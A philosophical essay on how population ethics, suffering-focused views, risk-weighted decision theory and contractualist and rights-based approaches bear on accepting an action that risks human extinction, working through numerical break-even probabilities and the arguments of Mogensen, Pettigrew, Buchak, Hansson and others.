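The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this conclusion may bear directly on extinction, because humans displace wild animals. Over about forty years, populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28%. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, a world without humans might contain more total welfare, spread across vast numbers of animals such as mice and fish.

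One reply divides welfare into higher goods, such as artistic creativity and scientific understanding, and ordinary pleasures and pains. It compares populations by the higher goods first and uses the rest only to break ties. No number of contented mice could then outweigh a flourishing human population. The same ranking could also be used to answer people who think that factory farming makes human survival undesirable, as long as farm animals' lives are bad only in terms of pleasure and pain. A serious drawback is that a few good human lives would then outweigh any amount of such suffering.

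Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to set a critical level, the amount of welfare a new life must exceed to improve the world. A new life's value is its welfare minus that level, so a life below the level makes the world worse. If each new life lasts 75 years, the 960 life-years for every person now alive amount to 12.8 lives. With a critical level equivalent to 50 good years, each of those lives adds 25, and later generations add 320 instead of 960. With safe refusal, the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 5%.

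If the critical level is 75 years, later generations add nothing, and the figure is 33% again. At 80 years, each future life makes the world slightly worse, although the people living those lives are glad to have them. Together, those lives subtract 64, so the baseline is worth −24, success is worth −4, and extinction is worth 0.

### If survival is worse than extinction

With these last figures the formula gives a break-even probability of 20/−4, or −500%, which is impossible. No break-even point exists because both results of acting, success at −4 and extinction at 0, are better than the baseline at −24. Acting therefore has the higher expected value however likely extinction is.

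The formula gives an even stranger result, a minimum risk instead of a maximum, if success is worse than the baseline and both are worse than extinction. Suppose success is worth −30, the baseline −10 and extinction 0. Acting is then better only if the chance of extinction is *above* 67%.

Anyone who thinks the world would be better without us needs an argument for that view. Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. A person's pains therefore count against creating that person, while their pleasures don't count in favour, and every life contains some pain.

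Mogensen finds a gap in this argument even if we grant the claims about pleasure and pain. Benatar says that a life with two periods of mild pleasure, each worth 1, and no pain is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. A life with great happiness worth 5 in one period and slight pain worth −1 in the other seems better than that life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To resist this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that a little pain is ever worth accepting for greater happiness later in the same life.

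Other people would welcome human extinction because of what we do to animals and the natural world. The reply to Benatar doesn't answer their argument, which doesn't assume that human lives are bad. Their argument depends instead on what happens to other species. A pandemic that killed only humans would end factory farming, but wild animals would still suffer from starvation and disease. An AI that destroyed the whole biosphere would also destroy everything environmentalists want to save.

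A person can rank extinction above survival without thinking it permissible to cause extinction. Someone who shares Benatar's opposition to killing would refuse the action at every level of risk, even though accepting it always comes out better in the calculation, because the value of the outcomes doesn't decide the matter for them.

### Giving priority to suffering

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing severe suffering is more important than creating happiness. People who hold these views often worry less about extinction than about "s-risks", scenarios in which severe suffering vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Such a scenario might involve enormous numbers of sentient digital minds.

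In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) defends one such position without relying on a general theory like utilitarianism. A central notion is a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. If we are driving an injured person to hospital to save them from chronic pain, it seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians. The same driving would be much harder to justify if its only purpose were to intensify someone's pleasure. Creating a happy person may also be a pure benefit, if we set aside the effects on everyone else. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but says the analysis is not merely an application of that doubt.

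Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only by means that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least don't increase it. Preventing wars would qualify, but a measure that saved humanity while making it more likely that someone would create billions of miserable beings would not.

In the numerical case, suppose we leave out the happiness of later generations, and 1 in 100 successes leads to a future so full of suffering that it counts as a loss of 2,000 life-years per living person. This lowers the average value of success by 20, from 60 to 40, which equals the baseline, so the break-even probability falls to zero. If refusing also carries a 1% chance of such a future, the baseline drops by 20 as well, from 40 to 20, and the break-even probability becomes 20/40, or 50%. This is higher than the original 33% because extinction would prevent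 the suffering as well as end lives. A suffering-focused view can therefore count for or against the action, depending on which choice makes terrible futures more likely.

It helps to distinguish what people value from what their values imply in practice. Values are downside-focused if they mainly favor making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if they mainly favor securing very good ones. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight will be upside-focused if they expect the happiness we can create to far exceed the suffering we can prevent. If they became pessimistic about the future, they could become downside-focused without changing their moral views. Someone who cares little about creating happy people may still work to prevent extinction because they care about the people it would kill.

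Critics of suffering-focused ethics usually target its most extreme form, negative utilitarianism, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains less suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ought to welcome a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone, since anyone who goes on living will suffer to some extent. Mogensen points out that this doesn't quite follow if only humans die out, because animals would go on suffering, but it does follow for a weapon that would destroy all sentient life. The objection has much less force against Knutsson, who doesn't judge actions by adding up suffering and thinks that greater benefits to others aren't enough to justify exposing someone to extreme harm without their consent.

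### If new happy lives are neutral

Many people are drawn to a more moderate asymmetry. They think creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to imply that extinction would be better than survival. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable, and on this view the happiness of all the others would not offset their misery.

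Mogensen argues that this inference fails because it assumes that adding something neutral to something bad must produce something bad. Consider three possible populations:

| Population | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is not worse than A, since it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A. Yet the first person is worse off in C than in A, and the only other difference is an additional happy person. Adding that person, though neutral in itself, has cancelled the first person's loss. In the same way, adding many happy people might cancel the badness of adding a few miserable ones, so survival need not be worse than extinction.

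Neutral additions can also cancel benefits. Suppose that in B the first person instead has 6 and the second has 1, and that in C both have 5. C is not better than A, because it only adds a happy person, and C is better than B. So B isn't better than A, although the first person has gained and the second has a life worth living. Even if science or art gives us a reason to ensure that humanity survives, the neutral addition of future people may cancel that reason too.

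In the numerical case, people who accept the asymmetry can't assign later generations a value of zero. Zero would mean that a world with additional happy people is exactly as good as one without them. If a world contains one person whose welfare is 5, adding a second person at 5 would leave it exactly as good as before, and so would adding that person at 6. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, even though one is better for the second person and no worse for the first. To avoid this, people who accept the asymmetry have to say that worlds with and without the additional people can't be ranked precisely, and then there may be a wide range of risks at which neither accepting nor refusing is better.

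### How much depends on the choice of view

Extinction might also be a loss for reasons unrelated to the number of happy people. It would leave projects such as science unfinished and might remove the only beings in the universe capable of acting morally. Some philosophers argue that humanity is valuable in itself and that we should preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Such a loss might not grow with the size of the future population. If it equaled 40 years of life per living person, the break-even probability with safe refusal would be 20/100, or 20%, whether the future contained a billion lives or 10^16.

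Mogensen thinks defenders of this last argument have overstated it. Humanity is capable of profound evil as well as art and science, so it may not deserve preservation for its own sake. Anyone who wants to preserve existing species and ecosystems must also consider that humans are destroying them at a rate comparable to the great mass extinctions.

Other familiar values also don't reliably favour survival. If inequality is bad in itself, this counts against survival, because each new generation adds more inequality. One can reply that equality is good in itself and that new generations add more of that too. For example, if 999 people are equally well off and one person is worse off, there are 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones. If the average level of human excellence is what matters, a long and comfortable decline could make our history worse as a whole, as a run of mediocre late films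 can diminish a director's career.

Mogensen finds the results often surprising and sometimes disturbing. The asymmetry about creating people doesn't support extinction in the way its critics and some of its supporters have assumed. The total view supports survival less straightforwardly than people assume, once animals count. The verdicts of several of these theories depend on facts nobody has established, such as whether most wild animals have lives worth living. Philosophers also disagree about how to treat the risk that the future goes badly, and Richard Pettigrew has argued that enough caution about this risk can make even the total view count against survival.

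## How attitudes to risk change the verdict

Someone who refuses the coin flip between doubling their remaining 40 years and dying at once may value the later years less, or may give extra weight to the chance of dying. In the extinction case, both kinds of caution can give the same break-even probability, but they rest on different claims and lead to different choices in other cases.

### Valuing later years less

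The first kind of caution is compatible with maximizing expected value. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and expected utility is the expected value of those values. If the function is concave, each additional year adds less utility than the one before. For example, if x further years of life have utility √x, forty years have a utility of about 6.3, while the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × √80, or about 4.5, the same as 20 years for certain. Economists usually represent risk aversion this way.

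### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) to describe the second kind. Start with the value of the worst outcome, which one is sure to get at least. Then, for each step up to a better outcome, add the size of the improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, this gives

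REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The risk function r turns chances into weights. It gives impossible benefits a weight of 0 and certain benefits a weight of 1, and it never gives a smaller weight to a larger chance. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a benefit with a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.25, so the coin flip is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20 years, the same as before.

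Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives the example of someone who could leave a dull job, worth 4, for a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than staying. But if each improvement over the worst outcome is weighted by the square of the probability of getting at least that much, the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and a cautious person stays. Buchak holds that either choice can be rational, because knowing how good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't settle how to trade off one's better-off possible selves against the worse-off ones.

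In the extinction case, accepting has only two possible outcomes, so its risk-weighted value is E + r(1 − p)(G − E). Setting this equal to B gives

r(1 − p*) = (B − E) / (G − E).

With squared weights and success worth 60 years, (1 − p*)² = 40/60, so the break-even probability is about 18%. The table shows the results for several risk functions when refusing is safe. The last column adds 960 life-years of later generations to both survival outcomes.

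| Risk function | Success = 60 | Success = 1,400 | Success = 60, later generations = 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (inclined to take risks) | 56% | 99.9% | 3.9% |
| x (neutral) | 33% | 97% | 2.0% |
| x² (cautious) | 18% | 83% | 1.0% |
| x³ (more cautious) | 13% | 69% | 0.7% |

Squaring the weights roughly halves the break-even probability when that probability is small, while counting the 960 life-years divides it by about 17. A moderate change in someone's attitude to risk therefore matters much less here than whether they count future people.

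### Why the two kinds of caution differ

Taking the square root of life-years also lowers the break-even probability from 33% to 18%, and from 97% to 83%. The condition is (1 − p*)√60 = √40, and squaring both sides gives the equation for squared weights. The two methods agree exactly here, but not for all outcomes. Suppose everyone were sure of another 100 years before any of this took effect, so that the three outcomes were 100, 140 and 160 years. The break-even probability would stay at 18% with squared weights but rise to 31% with square roots, because the square root function is nearly linear between 100 and 160.

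There are also choices that no utility function can explain. A patient can keep 40 certain years or enter a lottery with an 89% chance of 40 years, a 10% chance of 60 and a 1% chance of immediate death. With squared weights, the lottery is worth 0.9801 × 40 + 0.01 × 20, or 39.4 years, so the patient refuses it. If the same patient were gravely ill, the choice might be between an 11% chance of 40 years and a 10% chance of 60, with immediate death otherwise. The first would be worth 0.0121 × 40, or 0.48 years, and the second 0.01 × 60, or 0.6, so the patient would choose the second.

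Nobody who maximizes expected utility can choose this way. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of death replaces an 89% chance of 40 years in both options. This lowers both expected utilities by the same amount, so it can't reverse their order. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of years lived enters the lottery in the first choice and prefers the chance of 60 years in the second.

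The economist Maurice Allais devised the original version of this puzzle, with money as the prize, and people tend to choose as the cautious patient does. One defence of expected utility is that the description of the outcomes leaves out the regret of having given up a sure thing. This defence works better for money than for survival, because a patient who takes the 1% risk and dies cannot feel regret.

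In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable, although the other reserve offers 50 on average. A sceptic could explain the choice by concave utility, saying that she doesn't really value 100 species more than twice as much as 49. But Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that concave utility can't fully account for plausible levels of risk aversion.

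Philosophers still dispute whether Buchak's alternative is rational. Rachael Briggs and Pettigrew argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational, and Buchak defends her theory against them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew has since accepted that a wide range of attitudes to risk is rational.

The distinction matters most on the total view. If the value of an outcome is the square root of the life-years in it, an additional happy person counts for less when many others exist, which the total view denies. Someone who holds the total view can still adopt a cautious risk function, because it changes how they weigh chances, and every life still counts equally.

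### When survival could be worse than extinction

Pettigrew directs his argument at longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and improving that future. He grants them the total view, measures value in years of extremely happy human life, and considers four possible futures.

| Future | Value | Chance at present |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years, ten billion people at a time, nearly all very happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
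| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years, ten billion people at a time, nearly all in misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a peaceful and painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion happy life-years.

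Now let r(x) = x^1.5. This is moderate caution, since Sheila would value an even chance of 100 birds the same as about 35 for certain. The happy future now gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 0.3 in 10 million. The miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million, because it is the worst outcome and avoiding it counts as an almost certain benefit. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. The ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. With these figures, the reversal occurs once the exponent exceeds about 1.41.

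Pettigrew finds that the result holds under large changes in the chance of extinction and in how much a donation alters that chance. It is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if art, science and other goods make that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At 1.6, the Quiet End Foundation is still better even if the happy future is 8 times as valuable. The Happy Future Fund can also become the better choice by spending some of its money on improving the futures in which humanity survives, but if the Quiet End Foundation does the same, a cautious enough donor would still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

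The probability of the miserable future is more doubtful than any of these, since nobody has good evidence for it. If it were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would be the best choice at every exponent from 1 to 200, because the almost certain mediocre future would outweigh the threat of misery. Pettigrew's result is best understood as showing what follows if terrible futures are likely enough, but his model can't establish that they are.

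The same reversal can occur in the numerical case. If refusing has no risk besides the 1% chance of a future whose suffering counts as a loss of 2,000 life-years per living person, the effect of caution depends on which choice could lead to that future.

| Where the 1% chance of terrible suffering lies | Break-even probability, neutral | Break-even probability, squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33% | 18% |
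| After refusing | 67% | 94% |
| After success | 0% | none: refuse at any risk |

In the middle row, refusing is worth 20 years to a neutral person but only 0.2 to the cautious one. The cautious person would accept almost any risk of extinction to escape the chance of something worse. Risk aversion favours refusal only when accepting leads to the worst outcomes. If some futures are worse than extinction, we can't tell from someone's caution alone whether they will accept a higher or a lower risk than a neutral person would.

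### Maximin and precaution

The larger the exponent in the risk function, the less weight a person gives to any benefit that isn't certain. In the limit, only the worst possible outcome matters. This is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is best. When refusing is safe and extinction is the worst outcome, maximin forbids the action at any risk above zero, even one in a billion.

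If refusing also carries some chance of extinction, the two options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, whether accepting has a 1% risk and refusing a 90% risk or the reverse. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes also ignores the probabilities. Those outcomes are 40 years for refusing and 60 for accepting, so we would have to accept even if accepting carried a 99% risk of extinction and refusing a risk of one in a million.

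We could instead treat extinction today as worse than extinction in thirty years. If refusing can lead only to the later extinction, maximin again favours refusal. It would then forbid taking a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction today, even if that were the only way to prevent almost certain extinction in thirty years.

Precautionary principles direct people to guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" version that uses maximin only under three conditions adapted from Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must have unacceptable possible outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, and Hopster reports that everyone who writes on the subject seems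 to agree on this.

The numerical case doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because the probabilities are given and most people would care a good deal about 20 more years of life, let alone 1,360. In a real decision, nobody would know p, and someone content with an ordinary lifespan might care little about the gain. The principle would then support refusing, provided that refusing guaranteed an acceptable minimum. If refusing could also end in extinction, there would be no such guarantee, and the principle would give no reason to prefer refusing.

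Critics doubt that a single rule can guide precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about standard environmental cases, and argues that a varied set of practices drawn from navigation matches them better. Buchak's theory at least avoids the deadlock that arises when both options risk extinction. If refusing carries a 10% risk of extinction, squared weights put the break-even risk from accepting at 27%, compared with 40% for a risk-neutral person.

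### Whose attitude to risk should count

If several attitudes to risk are rational, someone deciding for the whole world has to use one of them. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three possibilities: the decision maker may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected.

Buchak combines the last two. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if he has a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him. Her principle is that we should decide for someone else using his attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise using the most cautious reasonable attitude.

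She defends this default by arguing that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off. If the heat causes agony, "it might have been a spasm" sounds like a poor excuse. Uncertainty about tastes is different, because if you don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, neither is the safe choice, and you may go by what most people like.

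Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. This weighting gives r(0.5) = 1/6. If the risk function is a power of x, the exponent is about 2.6, and the break-even probability of extinction is about 15% when success is worth 60 years and 75% when it is worth 1,400 years. Even someone near this limit could therefore accept a very large risk of extinction on behalf of others, if success were valuable enough and they didn't count future generations.

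Pettigrew accepts part of Buchak's principle. He imagines a climber who leads seven others and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would badly injure everybody. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take the group down, although five would go on. However, he rejects the idea that the most cautious reasonable attitude should always prevail. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people consider them too dangerous, and that a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a risk shouldn't stop you from taking it for him. He would instead average people's risk functions and give extra weight to the cautious, at least where someone might be harmed.

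These proposals give different answers in the numerical case. Suppose half of all people are risk-neutral and half use squared weights. A simple average of the two risk functions gives a break-even probability of 24%. Counting each cautious person three times lowers it to 21%. If squared weights were the most cautious reasonable attitude and we didn't know who held which attitude, Buchak's default would give 18%.

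Pettigrew also uses his principle to strengthen his argument about extinction. Most people are averse to risk, and he expects the same of future people. If we must adopt their caution when we choose for them, even a risk-neutral donor should perhaps support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to do so. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and he expects many readers to reject one of the premises.

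In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) objects that averaging risk functions and applying the result to total welfare is a poor way to respect anyone's attitude to risk. His example involves two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and a draw from 100 tickets. The table uses years of life instead of his sums of money.

| Ticket drawn | Plan 1: Afryea | Plan 1: Beom-seok | Plan 2: Afryea | Plan 2: Beom-seok |
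|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If Afryea and Beom-seok both use squared weights, they both prefer the second plan, for the same reasons as the cautious patient. Afryea gets 40 years for certain instead of the lottery, and Beom-seok gets a 10% chance of 60 years instead of an 11% chance of 40. But the total is the same under both plans whichever ticket comes up, so anyone who looks only at totals must be indifferent between them, whatever risk function they use. Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means considering each person's own prospect.

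Pettigrew points out that aiming at the greatest total can override a unanimous preference even without Buchak's theory. Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) responds to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew holds that morality may settle how valuable the outcomes are but leaves the risk function open, so we have to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected. Mogensen answers that if nothing matters except producing good outcomes, we have no special reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. A duty to defer to them must come from respect for persons, which a strict utilitarian does not recognize as a reason. This seems right, and it means that Pettigrew's argument has force mainly for utilitarians who are themselves averse to risk.

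Future people create a further difficulty. Someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no welfare level if it dies out, so Mogensen argues that we can't calculate how good the whole gamble is for them. We could calculate how good it is for them assuming they exist, then weight the results by the chance of each possible population. But he shows that this method can rate a prospect as worse merely because one of its outcomes contains an additional person with a life worth living. He knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

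The difficulty doesn't arise for people alive now, since each of them has a stake in every outcome. But they differ in their stakes as well as in their attitudes to risk. With squared weights and a gain of 20 years from success, someone with 5 years left would accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 55%, while a child with 75 years left would accept up to 11%. At a risk of 30%, the two would disagree about whether to go ahead despite being equally cautious, and their shared attitude to risk would not settle whose preference should prevail.

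## Whether a risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it

At a 10% risk of extinction, the action in the numerical case raises everyone's life expectancy. A person with 5 years left can expect 22.5 years, and a child with 75 years left can expect 85.5. Either might accept the gamble if offered it. But if a company went ahead without asking, many people would say it had wronged both of them, even if the world survived and they enjoyed the extra 20 years.

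People who object to a risk they haven't agreed to may be objecting to being exposed to it at all, and better odds wouldn't necessarily answer that objection. It is hard to state the objection without also condemning everyone who drives a car, since driving exposes other people to risk without their agreement.

### Rights and small probabilities

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates the victim's rights. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites both Nozick and Judith Thomson on this difficulty. If every probability of harm counted, driving would be forbidden, but if only harm that is certain counted, almost nothing would violate a right. Barbara Fried, quoted in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), observes that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger isn't certain to hurt you, because the gun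 may misfire.

One compromise is that the right lapses when the probability of harm is below some limit, such as one in a million. Nozick thought defenders of rights could not consistently accept this. They hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so they recognize no minimum size for a harm, and it is hard to see why they should recognize a minimum probability. Hansson points out that a small chance of a large harm need not have the same moral status as a small harm, but he agrees that the limit can't be derived from a theory of rights.

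### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson therefore asks what can override the presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, which he assumes everyone has. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

If we may expose someone to a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them, then a factory may poison its neighbours so long as the rest of the country gains enough. Requiring that the benefit go to the person exposed would protect the neighbours, but it would also let people forbid most ordinary activities that put them at risk. Two strangers, for example, could each forbid the other to drive, because neither benefits from the other's driving.

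If you and I let each other drive, we both benefit, and each of us accepts the same risk from the other. Modern life also requires more complicated exchanges. I may live near a factory whose products I never use, while people far away live near a factory that supplies me. Hansson's next rule therefore permits a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This rule would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and another enjoys most of the benefits, as long as the workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society, so Hansson adds that the system must be equitable and that each person can demand a fair share of its advantages.

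Under this criterion, someone who imposes a risk must show why it is acceptable to expose a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, and not just that the risk is worth taking overall. Even then, her right not to be exposed is overridden rather than cancelled, which suggests that whoever exposes her may still owe her something.

In the extinction case, the action has to be to each individual's advantage. The average break-even probability of 33% is therefore too high for the child with 75 years left, who gains only if the probability is below about 21%.

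The distribution of the benefits matters even more. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and success gives half of humanity 40 extra years and the other half none. The average is still 60 years, so the average break-even probability is still 33%, but half the world bears the risk and gains nothing. If the unlucky half instead gets one extra year and the lucky half gets 39, the action works to everyone's advantage at a risk of 2%. This arrangement resembles Hansson's two-class society, and his final rule would presumably forbid it.

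Reciprocity also poses a problem, because if one company may impose a 3% risk of extinction, it is hard to deny nine competitors the same permission. Ten independent risks of 3% combine to a risk of about 26%. If the 20 extra years come only once, this is more than the child could accept, even though each company's own risk is far below the limit.

Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it does not specify what counts as an advantage. A risk-neutral adult and a very cautious one may disagree about whether the same system benefits them. The result also depends on what the system is compared with, since everybody might be better off keeping cars and hospitals but rejecting one particular risky action than either accepting that action or giving up all risky technology. The criterion is most useful for ruling out cases in which some people bear the danger and others receive the benefits.

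### Defending the decision afterwards

Hansson has also proposed a test called hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, we imagine the various ways each option could turn out. From each of these possible futures, we look back and ask whether the decision was morally acceptable, given what we knew when we made it and the values we hold now. We should choose an option that is acceptable from all of these futures. If there isn't one, we should choose the option whose least defensible result is the easiest to defend.

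This differs from trying to avoid regret. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, yet still think the decision was right. The owner of a temporary building can defend having bought an expensive fire alarm that never went off, because there might have been a fire. When we look back on a decision, we may appeal to what could have happened as well as to what did.

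Suppose the company takes the 10% risk and loses, leaving everyone with minutes to live. The company could tell a mother that the gamble had raised her child's life expectancy by ten and a half years. She could reply that her child's life wasn't the company's to gamble with. Now suppose the company refuses the risk, and a patient is dying of a disease that success would have cured. The company could tell her that trying to save her would have meant a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, which sounds much easier to defend.

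At a risk of one in a billion, the answer to the patient sounds weak, and the company would have a far better defence if the harm occurred. The test therefore need not forbid tiny risks, whereas maximin forbids them when refusing is safe. The test doesn't set the point between these figures at which the verdict changes, and people will disagree about which excuses are good. Hansson intends the test as a framework for moral argument, so it would be unfair to expect a numerical limit.

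He also expects the test will seldom require us to look far ahead, because the differences between options usually become harder to foresee with time. Extinction is an exception, because we can predict with confidence that there will still be no people a thousand years later.

### What we could say to each person

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is permissible only if it can be justified to each person, which means it must follow from a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and they can't add their objections together. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering agonizing electric shocks in a television transmitter room. We can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. We ought to rescue him however many millions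 are watching, because no viewer has a complaint comparable to his.

Contractualists disagree about how to extend this to risk. Johann Frick, whose view Rüger sets out and criticizes, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
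- The third cures 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view). If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the first vaccine is worth 8 to a child called Ann and the second is worth 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, or only about any other child, we would choose the second. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we did what was best for them. With the third vaccine, we could not say this to the 1,000 children whom we knew it would fail.

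On the rival *ex post* view, we consider the complaints of the people who are actually harmed. The second vaccine will kill about 1,000 children and is practically certain to kill at least one. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first vaccine.

Rüger finds Frick's argument very seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one weaker. We must let the villain shoot either at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at all the others, disfiguring 25 people with flying glass and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.6 if the villain fires at the weak box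 and about 9.5 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

This is a serious problem for Frick, because the victim's fate is already fixed and we just don't know who the victim is. Steuwer proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids it. In one case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a dust cloud will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody has identified. Steuwer says this person has a complaint against certain death, even though we can't identify them. If a truly random wheel will pick the victim instead, then on his view nobody is yet certain to die, and each Californian can complain only about a tiny chance of death. Otsuka thinks we should be just as reluctant to spin the wheel as to release the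 dust.

### If everyone dies together

Much of this dispute disappears in the extinction case. Steuwer suggests that when a harm may not occur, the ex post view should assign a complaint to whoever turns out to be worst off and discount it by the chance that this person escapes harm. The table compares three prospects in which everybody faces a 10% risk of death.

| Prospect | Risk to each person | Chance that at least one person dies |
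|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance that everyone dies | 10% | 10% |
| A separate 10% risk for each person | 10% | practically 100% |
| Certain death for a tenth of humanity, chosen by lot | 10% | 100% |

If everyone lives or dies together, the worst-off person's chance of dying is the same as anyone else's. It isn't certain that anyone will die, so the ex ante view leaves out no undiscounted complaint. In the other two rows, someone is almost certain to die, and that person's complaint has almost its full weight on the ex post view.

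By this reasoning, the ex post view makes a 10% chance of killing everyone easier to justify than killing a tenth of humanity by lot. Many people will think this is backwards, since the lottery leaves more than seven billion survivors and allows humanity to continue. Contractualists consider only complaints that individuals can make on their own behalf, so they count the end of humanity only insofar as it affects individual lives. Anyone who thinks the loss is greater than this needs another moral principle to explain why.

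Some disagreement also remains because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose the risk is 25% and remaining lifespans range from 5 to 75 years. If we compare prospects, acting deprives the child with 75 years left of an expected 3.75 years, while refusing deprives the person with 5 years left of an expected 13.75, so the strongest complaint is against refusing. If we instead compare outcomes discounted by their probability, the child's possible loss of 75 years counts as 18.75, while the 20 extra years that someone may lose through refusing count as 15, so the strongest complaint is against acting. With these figures, comparing prospects favours acting below a risk of 33%, and comparing discounted outcomes favours it only below 21%.

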